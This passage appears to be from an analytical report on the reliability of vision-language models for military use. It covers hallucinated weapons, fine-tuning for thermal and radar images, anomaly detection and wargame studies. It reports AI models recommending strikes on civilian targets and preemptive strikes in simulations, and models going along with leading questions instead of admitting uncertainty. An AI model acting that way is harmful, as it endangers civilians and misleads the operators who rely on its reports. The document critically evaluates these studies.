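An army can avoid this loss by keeping both models and using each on its own sensor. Developers can also build models that keep the old ability. The system in *Thermo-VL* was built to add thermal vision to an existing model without changing how it handles color, and its score on color images stayed at 88.7%. With both a color and a thermal image, it scored 89.0%, compared with 75.8% for the Molmo model. On thermal images alone, however, it was only one point better.

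If a model's original parameters are frozen, an army can remove the parts added for new sensors and recover what the model could do with photographs. But the original model can't read radar, so preserving it doesn't show that knowledge learned from the web carries over. Adaptive judgment requires the model to use its general knowledge of an object, such as a harvester, to recognize one on a sensor where it has never seen one.

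A fair comparison between models and people should account for how hard radar images are to read. Ramirez and colleagues write that an analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell military vehicles apart on radar. An infantry soldier's general knowledge wouldn't carry over very well either, but the soldier would know that he couldn't read the image. A fine-tuned model may still name a specific vehicle, such as a T-72, when it can't read the image.

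### Synthetic images and an unfamiliar payload

Supporters of the models can answer that the problem is narrow training data, which simulation can broaden. An army can't photograph every vehicle in every kind of weather, but it can render them. In *DroneGround*, Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues (2026) used a game engine to generate about 100,000 images of drones carrying payloads such as boxes, bags and guns. The images cover seven environments and five kinds of weather, and they include birds that a program might mistake for drones.

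Their system resembles the one from Johns Hopkins. A detector finds the drone and cuts it out of the picture, and a vision-language model called PaliGemma describes what the drone is carrying. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 5,500 captioned images, of which only about 250 were real. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported payloads that are correct) and recall (the share of actual payloads that the system reports):

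F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On familiar payloads, the fine-tuned PaliGemma model scored 96.3%, and a detector trained on a fixed list of payloads scored 82.5%. Without fine-tuning, PaliGemma scored 88.2% on uncropped images and 91.6% on cropped ones, so most of its advantage over the detector came from its earlier training and from cropping.

The researchers also left all images of guns out of the fine-tuning data, then tested the model on drones carrying guns. It scored 80.4%, compared with 42.7% for the fixed-list detector under the same conditions. This is the best evidence here that a fine-tuned model can keep some of its open-world ability. The model often described the gun only as "a payload" or "an object below", and the paper doesn't make clear whether such answers counted as correct. They probably did, because a detector that had never trained on guns could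 hardly have scored 42.7% by naming them.

For an operator, "carrying an object" is a useful warning, and much better than "no visible payload" or "box". But PaliGemma's web training data must have included many images of guns. If the model could name guns before fine-tuning and could only call them objects afterwards, fine-tuning made it less specific. Pandat and colleagues didn't test the original model on the guns, so it is unknown whether this happened.

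The results also cover only ordinary color images, and the main test mixed synthetic and real pictures without scoring them separately, so it is hard to tell how well the synthetic training carried over to reality. Simulating other sensors is harder. A convincing thermal image needs the correct temperature for every surface, and a convincing radar image must reproduce how pulses bounce between metal corners. If the simulator gets these wrong, the model may learn its errors.

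### A test with vehicles left out

A held-out-class test would show whether a fine-tuned model has become a narrow classifier. The developers would fine-tune it on thermal or radar images of, say, 20 types of vehicle, and leave out five others completely. The omitted types should include civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, such as a combine harvester. Testers would then show the model all 25 and ask what each one is, without a list and with permission to say that it can't tell. What it says about the harvester would be the informative part:

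| Answer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "Combine harvester" or "farm machine" | Web knowledge has carried over to the new sensor |
| "A vehicle I can't identify" | The model can't name it but detects that it is unfamiliar |
| "Tank" | The model behaves like a narrow classifier |

The testers should run the same test on the original model. Otherwise, a failure could mean either that fine-tuning destroyed an ability or that the model never had it. They should also photograph each vehicle in ordinary light at the same moment. If the model identifies the harvester in the photograph but not in the thermal image, the problem is the sensor, not a lack of knowledge about harvesters. Comparing the foundation model with a conventional classifier trained on the same 20 types would show how much the foundation model adds.

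Testers should score the names by whether they are correct, instead of accepting each model's top answer. The test vehicles should be different individual vehicles from those in the training images, seen from different angles. Testers should also ask questions that were not part of the fine-tuning, such as whether the engine is warm or which way the gun points, because a model that can only repeat its training captions will fail them.

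Ma, Lu and colleagues and Pandat and colleagues each ran part of this test, and the results differed. Leaving out guns did limited harm to performance on color images, where the model's web training still applied. On radar images, where web training hardly applied, a model was only slightly better than chance at naming a group of vehicles it had not trained on. The critics' prediction that fine-tuning only moves the limit therefore fits radar fairly well but fits thermal images less well, at least for objects with familiar outlines. Until a model passes the full test on a given sensor, a commander should assume that, with that sensor, it can identify only the types it trained on and may mislabel anything else as one of them.

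## Do the models report objects that are not there?

Models do report objects that are not in the image, such as a rifle that nobody is carrying. These errors are called object hallucinations. In an attribute hallucination, the object exists but the model gets its color, markings, number or posture wrong. Models also mislabel real objects, for example by calling a shovel a rifle. Tests usually count this as an object hallucination too, because the image contains no rifle.

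The two kinds of error can corrupt different judgments, as the tractor example shows:

| What the model gets wrong | Example | Judgment it corrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A rifle beside one of the people | Whether they are civilians, and whether they are a threat |
| Marking | An enemy symbol on an unmarked carrier | Whose vehicle it is |
| Number | Three people instead of eight | How many people an attack might harm |
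| Posture | Hands on the gun instead of in the air | Whether they are trying to surrender |

A falsely reported rifle isn't always decisive, since farmers in many countries own rifles and even a correct report of one wouldn't prove that its owner is a fighter. But if the model also misreports posture, a surrendering crew could look like an ambush. Errors in attributes such as posture or number may also be harder to catch than invented objects. An officer who looks for a reported rifle may notice that it isn't there, but may not count the people beside a carrier when the report says there are three.

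### Expectation, unused detail and leading questions

Models learn which objects usually appear together. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects their answers to questions such as "Is there a ball in the image?" When there is only weak evidence in the place where the ball would be, the rest of the scene tends to decide the answer. In the paper's examples, GPT-5 reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none and failed to recognize a prominent train in an office.

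Suppose the pixels near a man's hands favor "no rifle" by 2 to 1, while the scene, a group of men in a trench, favors a rifle by 10 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 5 to 1 that he has a rifle. This reasoning is sensible when the expectations are accurate, and people use it too. It fails when a scene contradicts expectations, which is when armies need adaptive judgment.

Models also make poor use of details they have already encoded. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed this with pictures of animals, some of which had an extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a small open model's image encoder, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model was right only 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

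A leading question such as "What weapon is the man on the left holding?" adds a further expectation, that he has one. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how often models go along with misleading questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, did so 25.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a similar model from the previous generation. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes them more likely to invent an answer than to say they don't know.

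### Captions and yes-or-no questions

CHAIR, the first widely used measure, dates from 2018 and compares the objects in a model's caption with a list of the objects that people have labelled in the image. If the caption mentions men, a tractor and a rifle, but the list has only men and a tractor, CHAIR counts one of the three objects, the rifle, as a hallucination. It can't judge kinds of object that people weren't asked to label, and a model can improve its score by writing less.

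POPE, a test from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a truck in the image?" about equal numbers of present and absent objects. The answers are easy to score, but the questions cover only objects that a tester thought to ask about. Good models now do fairly well. Li and colleagues measured GPT-5's accuracy at 88.6%, and several small open models did about equally well.

Newer tests separate the types of error or make the task harder. Zhou and colleagues used 2,170 questions about images. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 14.0% of the questions about whether an object exists and 28.6% of those about attributes. Its predecessor did better, at 9.5% and 27.8%. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so an army can't assume that a newer version will hallucinate less.

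Drones and patrols produce many images of the same place, and models have more trouble with several images at once than with one. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%.

These rates seem hard to reconcile with Murlidaran and Eckstein's finding that invented objects, such as the lamp taken for a gun, had nearly disappeared from newer models' descriptions of film stills. The form of the question may explain much of the difference. A model can leave anything unclear out of a one-sentence description, but it has to answer a direct question such as "Is there a rifle?", which is the kind commanders will want to ask.

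### Objects out of place

Li and colleagues designed their test, ORIC, around objects that contradict expectation. They used everyday photographs from COCO, whose objects people had already labelled. For the "yes" questions, they needed objects that were present but unexpected. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, but not the photograph, and asked whether a particular smaller object was there too. If GPT-5 guessed "no", the object qualified.

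For the "no" questions, they needed objects that were absent but expected. They used CLIP to find a very similar photograph and to score how well each absent object's name fitted that photograph, then chose the objects with the highest scores. The test has 1,000 questions of each kind. The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in 2%.

They tested 18 vision-language models, each with four wordings of the question, and two detectors, which are programs that search an image for objects the user names. These are some of the results:

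| System | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8.3% | 44.9% |

(For GPT-5, the paper prints a figure equivalent to 11.4% of absent objects reported, but its other figures for the model imply 13.4%.)

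GPT-5 missed unexpected objects about twice as often as it reported expected objects that were not there. Both errors come from relying on the surrounding scene to judge which objects are present. On a patrol, the model could miss a rifle in a market more often than it reports a nonexistent one in a trench.

GPT-5 missed more objects on ORIC than on POPE at every object size, so size alone does not explain the misses, even though out-of-place objects are often small. It found 94% of large objects on POPE and 84% on ORIC. In a pilot with 50 questions, Li and colleagues used the same photographs but changed the object they asked about, for instance from a baseball bat to a vehicle. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% to about 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

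GPT-5 falsely reported about 4% of absent objects when the researchers picked them at random, but about 16% when they picked plausible ones. A model's false alarm rate therefore depends on which absent objects are tested, so an army cannot measure it once on ordinary streets and rely on that figure in a war zone.

The "yes" questions are probably somewhat unfair to GPT-5, since its own wrong guesses determined which objects went into the test. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. Psychologists have found that unexpected surroundings disrupt human recognition too, but ORIC doesn't include people's error rates, so its results alone don't show how large the gap between models and people is.

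### Familiar objects with a part added or missing

Tests with altered familiar objects compare models with people. Vo and colleagues added a stripe to the Adidas logo, a leg to pictures of animals and a row to game boards, and made similar changes to flags, chess positions, optical illusions and patterned grids. Five leading models from early 2025 identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered images. They averaged 17% on the altered ones, where about three-quarters of their answers would have been right for the unaltered versions. GPT-5 later scored 31%.

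The five models scored an average of 2% on the altered animals. People who saw each picture for two seconds scored 94%, and even those who saw it for a fifth of a second scored 50%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with 554 pairs of images and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy across 16 models was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so individuals would have done somewhat worse. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test.

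Missing parts were harder for the models than extra ones. The models gave the usual number of parts about 65% of the time when one was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. The carrier behind the tractor has lost a track, but a model might describe it as having two because carriers normally do.

Although it is reasonable to expect a dog to have four legs, the alterations were plain to see, and people changed their answers when they saw them. Soldiers will not meet five-legged dogs, but the tests measure a small part of adaptive judgment fairly directly, namely noticing that a familiar thing is wrong, which is how the fire officer knew to leave the burning house. They are the strongest evidence here against the claim that models handle unforeseen scenes about as well as people do.

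Telling a model what to expect can add to the problem. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) reminded models of what is normally true before asking about an altered image. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered versions. Giving a military model an intelligence briefing before each image may have a similar effect, because the briefing states what the enemy normally does.

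### Ten armed people in a thousand

Even a low rate of hallucination can make most alarms false if the thing the model is looking for is rare. Suppose a model watches a town where 10 of 1,000 people are armed. It finds 9 of them, and it wrongly reports a weapon on 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 people. The share of its alarms that are true is:

true alarms / all alarms = 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

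The model is right about 95% of the people in the town, but about 85% of the people it reports as armed are unarmed.

The same calculation in odds shows why the rarity of weapons matters. The model raises an alarm for 90% of armed people and 5% of unarmed people, so an alarm is 18 times as likely for an armed person. Before the alarm, the odds that a given person is armed are 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by 18, giving 18 to 99, or a 15% chance. If half the people were armed, the odds would start at 1 to 1 and the alarm would raise them to 18 to 1, or a 95% chance.

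In POPE and ORIC, the correct answer to half the questions is "yes". On ORIC, 84% of GPT-5's "yes" answers were correct. If it searched for armed people with the same error rates, and only 1 person in 100 was armed, about 5% of its "yes" answers would be correct. This is not an estimate for weapons, because ORIC's questions are deliberately hard and involve household objects, but it does show how badly a buyer could misread the published score.

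The same arithmetic applies to a sentry who sees weapons that aren't there. But a model can monitor many more people, so at the same error rate it will produce many more false alarms.

### What the remedies gain and cost

An army could wait to act on an alarm until a second detector also finds a weapon. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, both will flag, on average, 8.1 of the 10 armed people and 2.5 unarmed ones. The share of alarms that are true rises from 15% to 77%, but the army misses about one more armed person.

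The two programs' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, a different model repeated 39% of the first model's errors. If the second program repeated false alarms at that rate, 19 would remain and only 30% of the alarms would be true. ORIC suggests that detectors have the same weakness as the models, since Grounding DINO reported 45% of the plausible objects that were absent. OWLv2 reported far fewer but missed 37% of the objects that were present. If OWLv2's errors were independent of GPT-5's, requiring both to agree would reduce false reports from 13% to 2.5%, but the pair would find only 45% of the objects present, compared with 71% for GPT-5 alone.

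*Cropping.* Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% in Vo and colleagues' test, presumably because it removed much of what suggested the usual answer. Sun and colleagues found that crops and enlarged views helped the commercial models but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. Cropping can also remove useful context, as it did with the desert around the tank that GPT-4o called a boat.

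The system also has to find the right part of the picture to examine. The researchers in these experiments knew which part they had altered, but on patrol nobody knows in advance where to look. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, but it used them on only 30% of the questions. It got 52% of those right, and its overall accuracy rose by two points.

Some models can mark the position of each thing they count. When Molmo-72B did this, it scored 90% on the altered animals, far above the five leading models. Requiring models to mark weapons this way also seems promising, because an operator can check a marked rifle at a glance. But on the altered chessboards, marking positions lowered the accuracy of a smaller Molmo model from 24% to 8%.

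Telling models to look carefully helps only a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images had unrealistic counts, average accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added about four points. Vo and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61% by combining labelled examples with a much stronger hint, that a particular animal had an unusual number of legs. But someone can give that hint only after noticing the unusual legs.

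Li and colleagues had more success by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions like those in ORIC and rewarding correct answers. False reports fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, and missed objects fell from 25.5% to 24.1%. This was the only remedy here that measurably reduced false reports without increasing misses. However, the training and test photographs came from the same collection, and the model barely improved on a separate test of visual illusions. An army would probably need to repeat the training with its own sensors and objects.

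A model could abstain by answering "I can't tell" when the image is unclear, but current models rarely do this without further training. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 98% of the questions it should have declined, and several LLaVA models answered all of them. Li and colleagues cite a theory that this happens because scoring rewards a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. A system can abstain without missing more targets if somebody checks the doubtful cases, but if nobody has time, every armed person among those cases is missed.

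A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the reports it makes with 90% confidence are true. An operator could then ignore alarms below some confidence threshold. But models' stated confidence is a poor basis for doing so. In Vo and colleagues' test, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an average confidence of 91% in answers that were right 18% of the time.

Detectors give each object a numerical score, which is easier to adjust. But when Li and colleagues raised OWLv2's threshold from 0.25 to 0.35, it missed more objects and did worse overall. Suppose that in the town with 10 armed people, a stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% but makes the model miss four armed people instead of one. Then 38% of its alarms are true. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a false alarm leads to a second look or a strike.

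Calibration also depends on how common weapons are. A model that learned its confidence from images in which half the people were armed might correctly report 95% confidence in an alarm on similar images. In the town, where fewer people are armed, the correct confidence for the same alarm would be 15%.

### The missing test images

None of these tests measures how often a model reports a weapon that is not there. COCO's 80 categories include knives and baseball bats but no firearms, and the altered images show subjects such as animals, logos and flags. Military testers would need many pictures of unarmed people in places where weapons are common, including some people carrying objects that resemble rifles, such as shovels, crutches and camera tripods. They would also need pictures of armed people in places where nobody expects weapons. The images should come from the army's sensors, at realistic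 distances, with labels for posture, markings and number as well as objects. Soldiers should answer the same questions so the testers can compare their false alarms and misses with the model's.

Most of the images should show unarmed people. For nine in ten alarms to be true in the town, the model could wrongly report a weapon on only 1 of the 990 unarmed people, a rate about one-fiftieth of 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 again takes about 3,000 trials without a false alarm, and the images for those trials must come from more than one street.

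## Do the models interpret unplanned situations as trained people do?

A model can identify everything in a picture correctly and still misunderstand the scene. Tesla's driver-assistance software has disengaged because it detected traffic lights that a truck was carrying as cargo. The lights were real, but they weren't controlling traffic. Roboticists call such a scene a semantic anomaly, because each object is familiar but the combination changes what the objects mean. The tractor towing an armored carrier is another example.

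Experiments on semantic anomalies are the best evidence that foundation models can help with the second step of adaptive judgment, working out what a scene means. There is less evidence about the third step, choosing what to do, and little of it compares the models with trained people.

### Traffic lights on a truck

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues rebuilt the traffic-light truck in a driving simulator. They added billboards with pictures of stop signs, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, a detector turned the camera image into a list of objects, with short phrases such as "near the road". An early OpenAI language model read the list and reasoned step by step about whether anything on it could confuse the car.

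The model flagged 46 of the 50 anomalies. It also raised an alarm in 22% of the 1,585 observations that contained nothing odd, and in 46% of those at ordinary traffic lights. At two observations a second, the 22% rate means one false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average.

The scoring was generous too. An anomaly counted as caught if the model flagged it at any moment while it was in view. Under that rule, a program that raised alarms at random in 22% of observations would catch 92% of the anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds:

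1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

The model probably did much better than that, because an older kind of anomaly detector caught only 48% at nearly the same false alarm rate, 21%.

Most of the model's errors began with the object detector, which sometimes mistook a real stop sign for a picture on a billboard. When the researchers gave the model perfect descriptions from the simulator, it caught all 50 anomalies, and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. This supports the view that a model can learn from web text what traffic lights on a truck mean. But the model was nearly useless at spotting the detector's mistakes, which is the weakness that worries the critics most. It raised an alarm for 9% of the detector's errors and for 42% of its correct outputs.

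Elhafsi and colleagues also compared the model with human judgment. A robot arm had to put colored blocks into bowls with one extra object on the table. In 250 trials the extra object resembled a block or a bowl (one was a spatula with a square purple head, beside purple blocks), and in another 250 it resembled neither. People flagged every lookalike and none of the other objects. The model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the others. In one disagreement, the model received a text description of a light brown hat near an orange bowl and treated the colors as different, although they looked much the same on the table.

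The model agreed with people about what looked confusing, but it was not good at predicting when the arm would fail. The arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object present, often for no apparent reason. What looks odd to people may be a poor guide to what will make a machine fail.

### Stopping first and thinking afterwards

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the work between two models because a slow answer can be useless to a moving vehicle. A small model turns each observation into a vector and compares it with vectors from the robot's earlier, trouble-free operation. If even the closest match is poor, the robot treats the scene as anomalous. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary scenes would be flagged.

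The alarm means only that the scene is unusual. While a larger model assesses whether the anomaly matters, the robot slows down and keeps several safe fallbacks within reach. In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the fallback that the larger model selected. With a planner that did not account for the model's delay, it did so only 23% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues tested the larger model's judgment with written scenarios about an air taxi. The model had to distinguish harmless anomalies, such as a plane on a known flight path, from dangerous ones, such as a fighter jet. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer immediately, those figures fell to 65% and 6%. Llama 2, a small open model, chose a fallback for 52% of the dangerous anomalies and 46% of the harmless ones, which is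 close to guessing.

Reasoning step by step took GPT-4 about 19 seconds, whereas the simulated flights assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. The drone averaged 2.5 meters a second in one of those flights, and at that speed it would travel about 47 meters in 19 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but reasoning step by step still takes longer than answering directly.

The design resembles how a sensible soldier would handle the road with the tractor, stopping at a distance before working out who the people are. It also shows that noticing something odd doesn't require understanding it, as when the fire officer ordered his crew out. But the small model needs a record of normal operation, which an army arriving in a new country doesn't have. A detector trained at home might flag every street there.

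Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, applied the approach to small autonomous vessels. Conventional collision-avoidance software works from the positions and movements of obstacles, so it doesn't account for a flag that marks divers in the water. Their system gives a vision-language model a camera image with numbered routes that other software has checked for open water. The model picks a route or holds position until a remote operator takes over, which can take more than 20 seconds.

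The researchers compared the model's choices in 40 harbor scenes with the maneuvers that people judged acceptable or best. The model did better than simple geometric rules, such as holding course, and kept farther from fires. Those rules are easy to beat when the right maneuver depends on the meaning of what is in the scene. Still, the system is a good example of a limited role for a model, because the model can't invent a route and the operator can override it at any time.

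### Recognizing when to act

Tests on video are harder because the model has to follow events. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used clips from the hazard perception test that learner drivers take in the UK. A model with about 7 billion parameters caught roughly 77% of the hazards. That rate and its F1 score of 50.8% imply that only about 38% of its alarms were genuine. When the researchers compressed the model heavily, it caught only 10.6%. Shrinking a model to fit aboard a vehicle could therefore remove most of its ability to spot hazards. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) likewise found that models relying on prompts alone often missed critical anomalies and raised false alarms.

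*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could tell if a vehicle had responded appropriately. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign on a billboard but stop before a fire hose lying across the road. The model watched the part of a clip before the vehicle responded and predicted whether a driver should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compared its prediction with what the vehicle did.

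On 235 computer-generated clips, the model caught 77% of the wrong responses and raised false alarms on 12% of the right ones. Asking it to judge each clip in one step caught only 54%, with false alarms on 7%. The results look like a decline since 2023:

| Study | Material | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Text lists from simulated driving | 92% | 22% |
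| Sinha and colleagues | Written air-taxi scenarios | 89% | 10% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated driving videos | 77% | 12% |

But the tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend. The first model only had to flag that something was odd, the second had to determine whether it mattered, and the third had to infer from video what a driver should do.

In a variant of the test, the model caught 65 of 70 cases in which the vehicle reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the vehicle failed to react to a real hazard. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which treated "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so the monitor could not flag a vehicle that continued when it should have slowed. The clips came from only 15 families of scenarios, and one family, involving murals, accounted for half of the errors.

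If the pattern holds elsewhere, a test made up mostly of false threats would make a model look better than it is. Soldiers' adaptive judgment requires recognizing when an alarming scene is harmless, which could save the farmers beside the carrier, and noticing danger in an ordinary-looking scene, which could save the company behind the vehicle.

Adejumo and colleagues also tested how well eight models predicted the right action in 72 clips. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, gave exactly the right answer for 31 clips, or 46 under a more lenient standard. Guessing at random among the four actions would get 18 right on average, the same score as a model specially trained for driving. So these models were better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying exactly what a driver should do.

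### Comparisons with military experts

None of those experiments involved soldiers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, they differed systematically from the experts, in ways that varied by model. According to a summary in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), the models had stronger preferences than the experts for aggressive actions such as preemptive strikes.

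Agreement on half of the actions sounds low, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts disagreed among themselves. Suppose 70% of experts would take some action, such as sending a warship, and 30% would not. The chance that two experts picked at random would agree is:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A model that always sent the warship would agree with a random expert 70% of the time. It would match the experts better than they match one another, but only because it repeated the majority view. A headquarters that consulted ten such experts would probably hear roughly three objections, but it would hear none if it consulted the model ten times.

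The models in the wargame seemed to lack this kind of variety. They could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences, and when the researchers had them simulate a discussion among players, the simulated players hardly interacted. The study dates from early 2024, so its figures may not hold for current models, but the problem with measuring agreement applies to any model.

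DARPA's In the Moment program, which concerns battlefield medical triage, also starts from the fact that experts can disagree, in this case about whom to treat first. The program tries to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of people whom other experts trust, instead of scoring them against a single right answer. The same standard would suit the road with the tractor. Two good soldiers might disagree about whether to go closer, and a model could reasonably choose either option. It would fail if it did something neither soldier would consider, such as shooting at the white cloth.

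*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* compares models with soldiers more directly. Six officers, from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years of service, analyzed the same ten battle scenarios as three models. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models couldn't recall who had won. As each battle went on, they revealed developments such as supply failures. They concluded that letting AI lead on its own would be premature but that models could offer valuable support.

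The study's design makes that conclusion hard to trust. The researchers treated each battle's historical outcome as the correct answer, but they took the scenarios from a website for miniature wargames, and at least two of the battles never happened, including a 1977 clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. To check that the models weren't relying on memory, the researchers asked them which historical battle each scenario resembled. The models never answered correctly, but the invented battles had no correct answer, so those failures aren't evidence either way. The researchers also ran each model five times and analyzed only the fifth run, because they judged its reasoning more coherent and complete, while the officers apparently got one attempt.

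### Strikes on civilian targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models in a simulated air war would make choices that experts should agree are wrong, such as bombing a hospital to gain an advantage. Six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, each chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

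The law of war forbids attacks on purely civilian targets. An attack on a dual-use target may be lawful, but only after a careful assessment of the harm to civilians. Drinkall therefore counted the two kinds of strike separately. He ran 30 simulations for each model, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East:

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
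|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once. The differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance. The region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

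Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on three historical attacks of the same kind. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test of only a model's opening moves would have missed some of its worst behavior. The figures are rough, and Drinkall intends them only for comparing models.

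The models showed some restraint toward civilians. Six countries with three actions a turn for 14 turns can take 252 actions. Random choices would have included about 42 civilian strikes, far more than Llama's 3.47. But avoiding hospitals most of the time isn't good enough. The menu also stated what each target was, so the models did not hit civilians by mistaking them for something else. On the road with the tractor, a model would first have to work out whether the people were civilians, which adds another chance of error.

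Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and all three models are now old. The study also had no human players, and soldiers sometimes attack civilians too, so the results don't measure the gap between models and trained people. They do show that some models recommend unlawful actions more often than others. A buyer would want to measure this before using a model to draft plans.

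### A model in command of vehicles

The simulated battles in *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* measured how well models choose tactics. Two teams of five unmanned vehicles fought in an arena 30 meters long and 16 meters wide. The vision-language model saw the arena from above and described it, and the smaller language model gave each vehicle an action and a destination. The researchers ran ten experiments for each pairing of methods and reported these win rates:

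| Method commanding the team | Against a rule-based opponent | Against an opponent trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 58% | 72% |
| Trial-and-error learning | 67% | 56% |
| The two models without special training | 67% | 71% |
| The two models with special training | 83% | 80% |

The special training came from a hand-written expert system with 11 rules. Under one rule, the vehicles attack if a single enemy remains. Under another, the last surviving vehicle retreats if it faces several enemies. Before this training, the two models did about as well as the best older method against each opponent, so most of their advantage came from the kind of explicit rules that foundation models were supposed to make unnecessary.

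The trained models beat the rules used to train them, so they probably learned more than a list of instructions. In one battle, they sent two vehicles by separate routes to surround a pair of enemies, while the researchers would have expected both vehicles to attack one enemy together. The models also won despite frequent errors in the descriptions, which had hallucination rates of 21% and 24%. In the battle the researchers examined closely, most of the errors concerned exact positions, which the plan did not depend on.

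But the battles tested how well the models chose actions and gave them little to interpret. Every vehicle was a friend or an enemy, and nobody could surrender or turn out to be a civilian. The average decision took about 15 seconds, enough time for a vehicle at top speed to cross the arena. No human commanders took part, so the win rates show progress over older software but don't measure the gap with soldiers.

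### Whether a fluent answer shows reasoning

Some researchers doubt that language models reason at all, even when their answers are sensible. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, who work for the US Army, call the question "debatable" in an article for the Modern War Institute. They argue that language models, unlike older expert systems, work with probabilities and so cannot reason to a single answer. That doesn't follow, because a model can assign nearly all of the probability to one conclusion, and people who reason well are often uncertain too.

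Their evidence about errors is stronger. They cite research in which models showed some reasoning ability on a new logic problem but failed on altered versions of famous ones, because they gave the usual answer even when it no longer fitted. In other research, a detail that any person would recognize as irrelevant made a model err. The first failure resembles the one with the five-legged animals and is a serious fault in a system meant for unforeseen situations.

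Like Probasco and colleagues, they doubt that a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. At an Army workshop, an officer worried about recommending a course of action to his commander without being able to say why. If the model gives him a reason, he should check it against the map and the reports, even if it sounds convincing.

The article predates today's models, which have improved greatly on puzzles designed to be unlike anything in their training data. A model can't solve many of these by recalling the answer, so it is hard to argue that the models only produce fluent text. For practical purposes they can make inferences, at least on some problems. A commander needs to know whether this ability carries over to war, and arguments about whether it is "real" reasoning don't help much with that.

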